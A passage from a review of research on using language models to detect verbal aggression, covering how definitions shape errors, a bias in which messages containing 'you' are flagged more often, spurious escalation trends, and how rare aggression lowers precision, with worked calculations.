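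Updating the precedents is a lot of work. The library held 40,000 cases, and if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of them needed a new label. A large platform with paid moderators can relabel that many, but the developers of a small chat app probably cannot. Their users' private arguments would also be awkward to use as precedents.

### Listing what to leave alone

A developer who keeps a written definition can protect disagreement by listing messages that the model should not flag. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, wrote such a list for comments by Wikipedia editors. Their prompt is for a judge, a model that checks whether another model classified a comment correctly. It exempts six kinds of comment:

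- quotations of insults or threats that the writer does not endorse;
- disputes about edits, policy or moderation;
- criticism of content, organisations or systems;
- mild or isolated put-downs;
- administrative warnings;
- expressions of frustration, and explanations of the writer's own actions.

The prompt follows its list with twelve worked examples, some of which fit the list badly. It labels "Stay out of it, it's none of your business" as unsafe, though the remark is brief, contains no profanity and insults nobody. It labels two other comments as safe, one telling two named editors to get a life and one calling an editor a "WikiFascist". A detector of verbal aggression should arguably give the opposite verdict on all three. The exemption for mild put-downs is part of the problem, because it covers small insults as well as disagreement.

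Feng and colleagues combined this judge with a second one whose prompt lists unsafe content instead, so their results do not show how much the first judge's list helps. They counted the original classifier as wrong only when both judges marked it wrong. They wanted to catch more of its mistakes while raising fewer false alarms, but requiring both judges to agree can only reduce false alarms, because each judge alone would catch every mistake that the pair catches.

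Dragomir's restrictive definition exempts neutral mentions, references to hate speech and criticism of hateful content. When it replaced the basic definition, Llama's accuracy on sentences that quote hate to condemn it rose from 3% to 22%. Across the whole test, Llama's false positives fell from 501 to 424, but its misses rose from 84 to 179.

This definition is also narrower than the basic one, since it requires explicit endorsement of harm, exclusion or negative judgement. The written exceptions may have reduced the false positives, and the endorsement requirement may have caused the misses, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Writing an exception into the definition also does not guarantee that a model will apply it, since Llama still misjudged almost four in five of the quotations covered by an exception.

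Changing the wording of the definition can reduce both false positives and misses. The definition based on Reddit's policy describes attacks, harassment and threats in practical terms and calls for judgement in context. Compared with the basic definition, it reduced Qwen's false positives from 361 to 330 and its misses from 133 to 89. Llama also had fewer false positives with the Reddit-based definition, but more misses.

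### Scoring disagreement and hostility separately

A yes-or-no question forces the model to put firmness and contempt on one scale. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, use a prompt that keeps them apart. They wanted to measure receptiveness, which means showing in words that one is willing to engage with an opposing view. GPT-5.6 Luna scores each text from 0 to 4 on ten features, two of which matter most here:

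- **Disagreement** covers direct statements by the writer such as "I disagree" or "you're wrong".
- **Negative emotion** covers insults, contempt and scolding aimed at the other person. The prompt says that calm, firm disagreement should score low on this feature.

Under these instructions, "You're wrong about the budget" could score 3 for disagreement and 0 for hostility, while "Your budget is as pathetic as you are" would score high for hostility whether or not an argument came with it.

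Isley and colleagues then fitted a formula to 2,860 texts that people had rated for receptiveness. Each point of hostility lowers the predicted rating by 0.351, about four times as much as each point of disagreement (0.084), so the readers evidently distinguished between the two.

The formula also shows why a detector should act on the hostility score alone instead of adding the scores back together. The maximum disagreement score lowers the rating by 4 × 0.084 = 0.336, almost as much as one point of hostility, so an app that flagged every message with a low total would treat an emphatic but civil objection much like a slightly contemptuous one.

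There is no direct evidence yet that separate scores make a better detector of aggression. The combined receptiveness score correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for older software that counts words and phrases, but the 0.48 covers all ten features. Isley and colleagues did not measure precision or recall for hostility. They instructed the model to prefer a low score when the evidence is weak, which should reduce false alarms on disagreement but may cause the model to miss subtle hostility. A model that mistakes firmness for hostility can also give a high score for both.

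### A vague definition, rewritten in stages

The effect of each change is easier to see on a few messages. Suppose the members of an amateur choir use a chat app with this definition, which its developer improves three times:

1. "Flag any message that is aggressive or judgemental."
2. "Flag any message that contains an insult, a threat or a demeaning label for a person."
3. The second version, plus: "Do not flag disagreement, refusals, criticism of work or decisions, or insults that the writer is only reporting."
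4. The third version, plus: "Flag attacks that sarcasm or polite wording implies. If a message contains both an exempt statement and an attack, flag it."

The messages are invented, and the verdicts are a plain reading of each version rather than the output of a model.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That arrangement is dreadful and I won't sing it." | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
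| "Martin called me a tone-deaf cow. Can someone talk to him?" | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| "I disagree about the tempo, and you're an idiot for suggesting it." | Flag | Flag | Unclear | Flag |
| "We've put you at the back, where the audience will be safe." | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| "Late again, maestro! We nearly started on time." | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Unclear |

The second version doesn't flag the complaint about the arrangement, because its target is a piece of music and not a person. It still flags the singer who reports Martin's insult, an error the third version corrects. But the third version's list of exclusions creates a loophole. The message about the tempo contains both a disagreement and an insult, and the third version has no rule for which one decides the verdict.

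The fourth version of the definition closes the loophole and catches the quiet put-down about the back row, but it makes the verdict on the joke about lateness uncertain. Old friends of the conductor could send the joke affectionately, and members who want a new conductor could send the same words to humiliate. The developer cannot settle this by adding another sentence to the definition, because the message alone does not show the sender's intent.

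A real model's verdicts may not follow each version of the definition as closely as those in the table. Llama's trouble with quoted hate suggests that a small model might keep flagging the report about Martin even after the definition exempts it. To find out what the new sentence changed, the developer would need to run each version on the same set of labelled messages, with several of every kind.

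### Are clear rules enough?

Majumdar and colleagues provide the best evidence that clear rules help considerably. Detailed rules brought the models closer to human judgement, and several models that were simply given the policy had a higher F1 than the moderation system Bluesky was using. Users can also read written rules and object to them, which they cannot do with an individual moderator's habits.

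Neumann and colleagues accept that models will probably become more accurate, but argue that a deeper problem would remain. A rule in a prompt is only one of several instructions, and the model developer's own instructions take priority over it, so the rule is less binding than its author may suppose. Besides applying rules, moderators discuss unusual cases, hear appeals and notice when the community's norms have shifted. If a model takes over the daily decisions, the volunteers lose the practice that helps them revise the rules, and may start rewriting them to suit the model's misreadings. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a model should only assist people, since it cannot take responsibility for a decision.

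The technical part of this argument rests on earlier research, and better models could weaken it. Majumdar and colleagues' own results support the part about interpretation. They gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the same complete policy and looked at posts on which the models disagreed. Gemma often labelled a post "rude" and quoted the definition of rudeness, while Qwen judged it acceptable and quoted the exceptions. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these disagreements and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them.

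The same policy could thus support either verdict, and a longer policy might not have helped. When the models had to justify their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, each cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. Some of the disputes might disappear if the models and the reviewers could see the conversation around each post, which this test left out.

Clear rules can settle a general question, such as whether reporting an insult counts as aggression, once someone has chosen the answer. The joke has to be judged by someone who knows the choir. On Wikipedia or Bluesky, a moderator can make these decisions. In a private app such as SpeakSoftly, only the sender can overrule the model, usually in the middle of an argument.

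## Why messages that say "you" are flagged too often

Even when a developer defines aggression clearly, a model's verdict can depend on a word that isn't in the definition. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are much more likely to call an acceptable comment toxic if it contains "you". Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". People who disagree with someone usually address that person, so the error often affects ordinary disagreement.

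### Earlier surface cues

A surface cue is wording that often accompanies hostility but is not hostile in itself. In 2024 the best-known example was the name of a minority group. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo on implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without openly hateful words. They removed statements with profanity and kept equal numbers of hateful and acceptable ones. LLaMA and Mixtral often flagged harmless statements that named a group, such as a headline about vandals targeting the home of black women. With a multiple-choice prompt, Mixtral flagged every statement in one of the three datasets, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was better balanced overall.

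To catch such errors by sending uncertain verdicts to a person, developers need a well-calibrated model, meaning one that is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Zhang and colleagues tried three measures of confidence: the percentage the model gave, the agreement between repeated runs, and the probability of the answer word. Each measure stayed within a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard, and the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

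These models are now old. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two newer models were better calibrated than its human tester on multiple-choice questions, but newer models were not always better than older ones. It did not test the models on hostile messages.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that swear words and slurs also raise the risk of a false alarm, but about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 Turbo called "Yes you are." toxic. The researchers suspected that models associate some topics with toxicity, so they put a short introduction before each of 5,000 acceptable comments. Compared with a neutral introduction, one that mentioned politics raised the false-positive rate slightly in three models, by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

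Group names seem to mislead current models much less. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models on the HateCheck sentences in September 2026. Each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences, was at least 95.3%, so none flagged more than about 9% of the acceptable sentences. The small 2024 models in Dragomir's test flagged far more. When Wang and Song changed only the group name, the differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. But two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, sometimes because they read "women like you" as an attack on one individual.

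### False alarms in news comments

Yue and Vance used Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news articles. Crowd raters, usually four per comment, had judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. By that standard, 7.6% of the 1.25 million comments in the study were toxic. Given the same question and definitions as the raters, Haiku labelled 22% of the comments toxic. Sonnet was run on a 5% sample and labelled 27% of it toxic.

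The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the crowd had accepted. The count of second-person words includes "your", "yourself" and "you" used to mean "anyone".

| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Detoxify is an older classifier trained on labelled comments, which Yue and Vance used as a stand-in for Perspective. For the last row, they picked one of each comment's raters at random and compared that person's vote with the majority of the others, to show how far an ordinary reader departs from the majority. Individual raters also flagged comments with many second-person words more often, but less than twice as often, while Haiku flagged them about four times as often.

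The pattern also held among comments of similar length, so it does not appear only because long comments have more room for both "you" and insults. The table still does not prove that the word itself causes the false alarms, because comments that address someone may also contain more objections, or more rudeness that falls just short of the crowd's standard.

### Changing only the pronoun

To isolate the effect of "you", Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" or "them" and gave each model both versions in the same shuffled batch. The replies were at least two levels down a thread, and fewer than 20% of raters had called them toxic. Haiku flagged 28.4% of the originals and 19.5% of the edited versions. Sonnet's rate fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Changing "they" to "you" in other acceptable replies raised Haiku's rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

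Automatic replacement can produce clumsy English. As a check, Sonnet paraphrased each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the first set and 18.1% of the second, almost the same difference as before.

The effect grew with the number of words replaced. Among comments the crowd had accepted, Haiku's flag rate fell by 4.8 points when the edit replaced one word, 8.7 points when it replaced two and 13.0 points when it replaced three. A single "you" therefore changes Haiku's verdict on only about one acceptable comment in 20.

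Some of this sensitivity to "you" may be reasonable, because an insult to someone's face can be more hostile than the same remark about someone absent. Nobody asked people whether the edited comments seemed less hostile. The edit also reduced the share of toxic comments that Haiku flagged from 74.0% to 65.1%, so a model that ignored "you" would miss more real attacks. Haiku still flagged almost a fifth of the acceptable replies after the edit, so "you" accounts for only about a third of its false alarms in that group.

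### Is the threshold just too low?

Haiku labeled about three times as many comments toxic as the crowd did. A model with a low threshold flags borderline comments, and if many of those say "you", comments with "you" would get more false alarms even if the model weren't biased against the word. The comparison with Detoxify in the table cannot rule this out, because Yue and Vance set Detoxify to flag only as many comments as the crowd did.

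They therefore asked Haiku and Sonnet to rate each comment in the 5% sample from 0 to 100, and flagged only the highest-rated comments, as many as the crowd had flagged. They did the same for five open models, using the probability of a "toxic" answer as the rating. For all seven models, the false-positive rate was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as high among comments with at least four second-person words as among comments without any. Haiku's ratio was 4.1 at its own threshold and 5.1 at the stricter one, so the stricter threshold did not remove the bias.

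The pronoun edits are also free of the threshold problem, because the model judged both versions by the same standard.

The threshold still affects how many people receive a false alarm. At the crowd's flag rate, the open model Qwen flagged acceptable comments with "you" 4.0 percentage points more often than those without. For Haiku at its own, looser threshold, the gap was 16.3 points. The bias is not unique to language models, since Detoxify at the crowd's rate flagged acceptable comments with "you" 3.2 times as often as those without, a gap of 2.9 points.

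### Why disagreement suffers

The pairs below are invented, and each objection keeps the same substance in both versions.

| Without address | With address |
|---|---|
| "That is wrong." | "You are wrong about that." |
| "The figures don't support that." | "Your figures don't support that." |
| "The minutes don't say that." | "You won't find that in the minutes." |

All six are ordinary disagreement, so a detector of verbal aggression shouldn't flag any of them. A model with this bias is somewhat more likely to flag the right-hand versions, which are how many people naturally reply. In Civil Comments, 23% of the acceptable comments that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. These words also seem to affect flagging more in replies. Removing them lowered Haiku's flag rate by 8.9 percentage points among the deeper replies but by only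 2.9 points among comments that start a thread, although both groups contained about two such words per comment.

Telling the model that disagreement is not an attack reduces the bias but does not remove it. On Wikipedia talk pages, Haiku answered a general question about toxicity and then a narrower one about personal attacks. The second prompt said that disagreement, criticism of edits and firm but civil language were not attacks. The gap in how often Haiku flagged acceptable comments with and without "you" fell from 16.5 points to 7.8. The exact improvement is hard to measure because some comments without a personal attack may still be toxic.

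Haiku flagged even more replies when it also saw the comment each one was answering, 31% instead of 22%. Among acceptable replies where both comments addressed someone, it flagged 36% at the first level of a thread and 50% at the fifth level or deeper. Changing the pronouns in both comments reduced these rates only to 30% and 41%, so something else in these exchanges also led Haiku to flag them.

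The bias may be weaker in private chats, where people address each other all the time. In a collection of dialogues between people and chatbots, more than half of the acceptable messages contained "you", and Haiku flagged these no more often than the acceptable messages without it. But it flagged messages with three or more second-person words more often than messages with none. Yue and Vance did not test conversations between partners, so the size of the problem in an app like SpeakSoftly is unknown.

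### Was the crowd too lenient?

In some cases, the model clearly detected rudeness that the raters missed. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but it is an insult. Wang and colleagues' false positives also include "Can you read?" Some of the errors counted above would therefore be correct detections of verbal aggression. Haiku was inconsistent, though, because it did not flag the insult about paint chips when "they" replaced "you".

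Yue and Vance tested the objection in several ways:

- They kept only comments that received no vote for toxicity or for any related label, such as insult or threat. Haiku's false-positive rate still rose from 8.3% with no second-person words to 42.9% with four or more.
- They used a second set of ratings for 9,903 replies, from people who had seen the preceding comment. These raters called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Context made people more lenient and Haiku stricter.
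- They lowered the crowd's standard by counting the comments with the largest shares of toxic votes as toxic, until the total matched Haiku's. Toxicity defined this way still did not rise as threads got deeper, though Haiku's flags did.

The crowd may have been slightly too lenient toward deeper replies. Among comments that the crowd accepted, the share that the Civil Comments platform had rejected in its own moderation rose by 0.25 points with each level of replies. This leniency can explain some of Haiku's false positives but not all of them, because they rose about four times as fast. People also often disagree about what counts as aggressive, which raises the wider question of whether crowd labels can be trusted at all.

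### A false finding about long conversations

Researchers have often asked whether online conversations become more hostile as they go on. Many measured this with Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues describe how the field kept using it after its problems were known. With Perspective closing, language models are the obvious replacement.

Toxicity in Civil Comments falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of replies when measured with the crowd's labels. It rises by 0.93 points per level with Haiku's labels and by 1.24 with Sonnet's. A researcher who used only Haiku would conclude that conversations escalate, with toxicity almost 5 points higher at the fifth level than at the start.

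Yue and Vance give an example of how this happens. Suppose that at every depth of a thread, 10% of comments are toxic and a model detects 80% of them. The model also flags 5% of acceptable comments at the start of the thread, and one percentage point more at each level below.

- At the start, it flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of all comments.
- Six levels down, it flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.11 × 90% = 17.9%.

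The measured rate rises by 0.9 points per level, although the conversations have not changed at all. More generally, the error in the measured trend has three parts:

measured trend − true trend = (recall − false-positive rate − 1) × true trend + trend in false positives + trend in detections

The first part comes from errors that are equally common at every depth. As long as recall exceeds the false-positive rate, these errors can weaken a trend but cannot create or reverse one. For Haiku, the three parts are 0.06, 0.94 and 0.04 points per level, so about 90% of the error comes from false positives that become more common with depth.

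Yue and Vance checked for this directly with a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. They took only the comments that the crowd had accepted and measured whether the model flagged them more often at greater depth. Haiku's rate rose by 1.02 points per level, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater and at most 0.07 for the trained classifiers. Among comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's rate instead fell slightly, by 0.16 points. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" throughout the 5% sample, the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's shrank by two thirds.

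Tightening the threshold also helped, but setting it so that the 0 to 100 ratings matched the crowd's flag rate still left about a third of the gap for both Haiku and Sonnet. Changes to the prompt that might seem helpful widened the gap.

| Prompt given to Haiku | Gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's, in points per level |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1.24 |
| Told that addressing someone is not by itself toxic | 1.50 |
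| Given eight labelled examples | 1.53 |
| Allowed to reason at length before answering | 2.07 |

The eight examples slightly improved Haiku's agreement with the crowd, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.27, but made the trend across depths less accurate. Kappa combines comments from every depth, so it doesn't show at which depths the errors occur. Yue and Vance calculate that a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

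The usual correction for known error rates makes the error larger here, because Haiku's false-positive rate changes with depth. The correction divides by recall minus the false-positive rate (0.65 − 0.19 = 0.46), which increases the false rise from 0.93 points to about 2.0.

Haiku's labels change other findings too. Toxicity rises with thread length almost 13 times as steeply in Haiku's labels as in the crowd's. Yue and Vance also compared news sites in pairs. In 74 pairs, the crowd's labels clearly showed which site had more toxic comments, but Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of them.

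The bias does not always make conversations appear to escalate. In a collection of Reddit conversations labelled for hate speech, Haiku flagged acceptable posts more often when they contained "you", but its other errors became less common deeper in the conversation, and this decline outweighed the effect of "you".

### Correcting the trend with human labels

Yue and Vance propose a method called Threadsafe, which uses the model to decide which comments people should label. It has four steps:

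1. The language model and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small first sample, and a statistical model learns to predict their labels from the scores and each comment's place in the conversation.
3. People label more comments in four rounds. The program favours comments that strongly affect the trend and whose labels are hard to predict.
4. The program estimates the trend from its predictions for all comments, then corrects the estimate with the human labels.

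The correction gives more weight to comments that were less likely to be selected. Suppose the program gives a comment a 20% probability of being toxic and has a 1 in 50 chance of selecting it for people to label, and they label it toxic. The prediction was too low by 0.8, and the program multiplies this error by 50 because the comment represents others that nobody labelled. Because every comment's chance of selection is known, the corrections cancel the prediction errors on average, however biased the language model is.

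The researchers tested Threadsafe on collections that people had already labelled in full, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer. Its 95% intervals contained that answer about 95% of the time. For the trend with depth in Civil Comments, 1,000 human labels gave a typical margin of error of 0.54 points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise. With 250 labels, the margin was 1.34, too wide to rule it out. Even with 8,000 labels, the margin was 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

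Threadsafe estimates what the human raters would have found, so if the raters are too lenient, the estimate will be too. It also corrects only the overall trend, not the model's label for each comment, so it cannot help an app decide whether to intercept "You are wrong about that."

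## Twelve models on Wikipedia arguments, and what rarity does to precision

About 7.6% of the news comments that Yue and Vance used were toxic, which is roughly the natural rate. Many tests contain a much larger share of hostile messages. These tests can still measure recall and the false-positive rate, but the precision they measure is much higher than users would see where hostile messages are rare. Two tests from 2025 show how large the difference can be.

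### The Wikipedia test

Chen and Yu (2025), in *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, compared twelve language models from 2024 and 2025 with a much smaller model of their own. They tested the models on comments from discussions between Wikipedia editors, and about ten crowd workers had judged each comment. They used three sets of labels: personal attacks, aggression (hostile intent and tone) and toxicity (damage to constructive discussion). The majority's judgment set each label, and ties counted as uncivil.

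In the full collection, 13.5% of comments were attacks, 14.7% were aggressive and 11.5% were toxic. Chen and Yu built a balanced version, with roughly half the comments uncivil, and kept a tenth of it for the final test.

They mistakenly describe the original shares as the real-world prevalence of incivility on Wikipedia. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon collected the comments labelled for attacks for *Ex Machina* (2016), and found that only 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen comments were attacks. To get enough examples of attacks, they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

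The first four rows below give the lowest and highest scores among the twelve language models.

| | Personal attacks | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.807–0.895 | 0.782–0.888 | 0.832–0.899 |
| Precision | 0.782–0.927 | 0.796–0.910 | 0.809–0.921 |
| Recall | 0.608–0.972 | 0.564–0.926 | 0.713–0.972 |
| F1 | 0.734–0.883 | 0.696–0.877 | 0.804–0.898 |
| F1 of Chen and Yu's model | 0.875 | 0.892 | 0.910 |

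Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest accuracy, recall and F1 on all three tasks and missed 44% of the aggressive comments. The other eleven models were within about three percentage points of each other in accuracy but differed much more in how readily they flagged a comment.

Chen and Yu do not report the prompts, so readers cannot tell what definition of aggression the models received or whether they answered the same question as the crowd workers. Because the wording of a definition can change a model's errors considerably, the scores depend on the unreported prompts as well as the models.

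### What the graph adds

Chen and Yu's own model is a graph neural network, which combines information from linked items. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model turns each comment into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The program links comments whose lists are very similar. If a comment has too few close matches, the program links it to the nearest ones available.
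3. One branch of the network combines each comment's numbers with those of its neighbours, while another branch uses the comment alone.
4. The network decides how much weight to give each branch and estimates the probability that the comment is uncivil.

A text-only classifier would classify "Did you even read the article?" by itself. The graph model also uses similar questions from elsewhere on Wikipedia, but it is not given the comment that the question answers, who wrote it, or how the two editors usually talk to each other. Chen and Yu write that the model can reason over the "broader interaction context", but they acknowledge that it links comments only by similar text and suggest adding replies and authors in future work.

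The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen uncivil comment a higher score than a randomly chosen civil one. The graph model had the highest AUC on all three tasks, but its lead over the best language model was small: 0.957 against 0.944 for attacks, 0.962 against 0.953 for aggression, and 0.970 against 0.963 for toxicity. Four of the language models had a higher F1 than the graph model on attacks.

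The links between comments may not explain this lead. Chen and Yu trained their model on thousands of labels from the same crowd that supplied the right answers, so it could learn that crowd's standard. Such training can work very well without a graph. In 2016, Wulczyn and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.966 for personal attacks with a simple network that used only short sequences of characters. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Wulczyn and colleagues tested on a different selection of the comments, and Chen and Yu's treatment of ties may have made their own test harder. Chen and Yu write that robustness tests confirmed the value of both branches, but they give no score for a version without the graph.

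### Three models on YouTube comments

*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos. Two reviewers labelled 1,334 of them (26.3%) harmful, meaning bullying, sustained harassment, severe insults or death-related threats. The share was high because Muminovic chose only videos where more than 20% of the comments in a pilot sample were abusive.

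The reviewers agreed on 91% of the comments before they discussed their differences. Muminovic reports a kappa of 0.83, but 91% agreement gives only about 0.77 if each reviewer called a quarter of the comments harmful.

All three models received the same short prompt to decide whether a comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language". The prompt did not define these terms. It included an instruction to understand the context, although the models saw only the comment itself.

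| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments flagged | 1,122 | 1,167 | 961 |
| Harmful comments missed | 212 | 167 | 373 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 143 | 354 | 83 |
| Precision | 0.887 | 0.767 | 0.920 |
| Recall | 0.841 | 0.875 | 0.720 |
| False-positive rate | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.022 |
| F1 | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.808 |

Gemini and Claude had almost the same F1, but about two thirds of Gemini's mistakes were false alarms, while more than four fifths of Claude's were misses. A company that compared only F1 scores would treat the two as interchangeable, even though Gemini would annoy its users with false warnings and Claude would miss more than a quarter of the abuse.

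Gemini often flagged expressions of concern, such as "please take care of yourself". GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the reviewers considered ordinary criticism of a performance. All three models missed some mockery and coded insults.

Muminovic suggests using Gemini as a first filter and sending the comments it flags to Claude or a person. With Claude as the second check, the pair would raise at most 83 false alarms on these comments. It would also miss at least 373 harmful ones, because any comment Claude doesn't flag would go through, even if Gemini had flagged it.

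### Calculating precision when aggression is rare

Flagged messages come from two groups. The aggressive ones make up a share of all messages equal to recall × prevalence, where prevalence is the share of messages that are aggressive. The acceptable ones make up a share equal to the false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first group divided by both together:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

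Chen and Yu don't report false-positive rates or the exact share of aggressive comments in the test, but both can be calculated from the scores they report. Mistral Large detected aggression with an accuracy of 0.880, precision of 0.832 and recall of 0.917. Let p be the share of aggressive comments.

- The model missed 8.3% of the aggressive comments, or 0.083p of all comments.
- It correctly flagged 0.917p. These were 83.2% of its flags, so the wrong flags amounted to 0.917p × 0.168 / 0.832 = 0.185p.
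- Accuracy of 0.880 means that 12% of the verdicts were wrong. So 0.083p + 0.185p = 0.120, which gives p = 0.45.
- The wrong flags were therefore 0.185 × 0.45 = 0.083 of all comments. Acceptable comments made up the other 0.55, so the false-positive rate was 0.083 / 0.55, or about 15%.

The same calculation puts the share of aggressive comments at 44–45% for every model in the test except Amazon's Nova Premier, where it is 42%. The lower figure may be because Nova Premier did not return a usable answer for every comment.

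If only 5% of messages are aggressive and Mistral Large keeps the same error rates, its precision falls from 83% to 24%:

(0.917 × 0.05) / (0.917 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.046 / 0.188 = 0.24

Three in four warnings would then be wrong, even though the model tells the two kinds of message apart just as well. The next table applies its error rates to 1,000 messages with different shares of aggression.

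| Share aggressive | Aggressive messages flagged | Acceptable messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (the test) | 413 | 83 | 83% |
| 14.7% (the full labelled collection) | 135 | 128 | 51% |
| 5% | 46 | 143 | 24% |
| 1% | 9 | 149 | 6% |

A share of 5% is plausible for public comments. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses a large archive of news comments, of which 5.9% are toxic. The share of attacks among randomly chosen Wikipedia comments is closer to the share in the last row.

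*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) likewise points out that a classifier for abusive accounts needs lower error rates to reach the same precision when those accounts are rarer. If 5% of all messages were aggressive, a model with Mistral Large's recall could flag at most 4.8% of acceptable messages for at least half of its warnings to be right. If 1% were aggressive, the limit would be 0.9%.

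Chen and Yu chose AUC as their main measure because an uneven mix of classes hardly affects it, but for the same reason it cannot show how many warnings will be wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing in 2015 that precision depends on prevalence in a way that ROC measures do not.

### Rarity also changes the ranking

A model that does well on a balanced test can fall behind a more cautious one when aggression is rare. The false-positive rates below come from the same calculation as Mistral Large's, and the last two columns assume that 5% of messages are aggressive.

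| Model, on aggression | F1 in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 5% | F1 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 0.70 | 4% | 40% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 7% | 37% | 0.50 |
| Chen and Yu's graph model | 0.89 | 8% | 36% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.88 | 11% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Mistral Large | 0.87 | 15% | 24% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.86 | 19% | 20% | 0.33 |

Nova Lite had by far the lowest F1 in the test, but if only 5% of messages were aggressive, its F1 would be higher than those of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 3.7. It would still miss 44% of the aggressive messages, which may be unacceptable whatever its F1.

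The two YouTube models with similar F1 scores would also differ at 5% prevalence. Gemini's precision would be 33% and its F1 0.48, while Claude's would be 63% and 0.67. GPT-4.1, which performed clearly best in Muminovic's test, would have a precision of 54% and an F1 of 0.66, slightly below Claude's.

Balanced training data makes a classifier learn the features of each class instead of just learning that one class is more common, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), a study of Reddit. The final test data does not need to be balanced too. The researchers who used the news archive balanced their training examples but kept toxic comments rare in the much larger set they used to test their method.

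### When the error rates change too

The formula is exact, but the 24% estimate assumes that Mistral Large would make errors at the same rate in another setting. That assumption is doubtful, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

One reason to expect better precision is that the acceptable Wikipedia comments were probably harder to classify than average. Based on figures from Wulczyn and colleagues, nearly two thirds of the comments without an attack came from users whom Wikipedia blocked around that time. Many of these users were presumably in a dispute. Among calmer messages, Mistral Large might flag far fewer than 15% of the acceptable ones. If it flagged 5% of them, its precision would be 49% instead of 24%.

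The error rate could move the other way in private messages, for example if a model tends to flag comments that say "you". Hostility could also be harder to recognise when two people know each other well, which would reduce recall.

The question in the prompt can matter more than the setting. Yue and Vance gave Claude Haiku 5.5 posts from Reddit and the social network Gab that people had labelled for hate speech. When they asked whether a post was toxic, Haiku flagged 33% of the non-hateful Reddit posts and 38% of those from Gab. When they asked about hate speech, it flagged 6% and 13%. Some of the extra flags were correct answers to the first question, since an insult can be toxic without being hateful. But a developer who measured the false-positive rate with one question and then used another in the product would badly misjudge its precision.

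Prevalence is also uncertain. If couples use an app like SpeakSoftly only during arguments, far more than 5% of their messages may be aggressive, which would raise precision. If they leave it on all day, most of their messages will be about things like shopping and trains, and a larger share of the warnings will be wrong unless the model almost never flags such messages.

### Results with newer models

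The twelve models and the three YouTube models are now old. The nearest equivalent with current models is Yue and Vance's work on news comments. Their test already had a realistic mix of toxic and acceptable comments, so the results need no adjustment for rarity. Haiku detected 65% of the toxic comments and flagged 19% of the acceptable ones, for a precision of about 22%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 detected 75% and flagged 23%, for a precision of about 21%. Some of these false alarms were real insults, so 22% probably understates how often a careful reader would agree with Haiku.

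Haiku agreed with the human labels much more on Wikipedia conversations, where it answered a narrower question about personal attacks, than on the news comments (kappa of 0.65 versus 0.25). The older classifier Detoxify reached 0.91 on the same Wikipedia conversations, but its training data may have included some of them.

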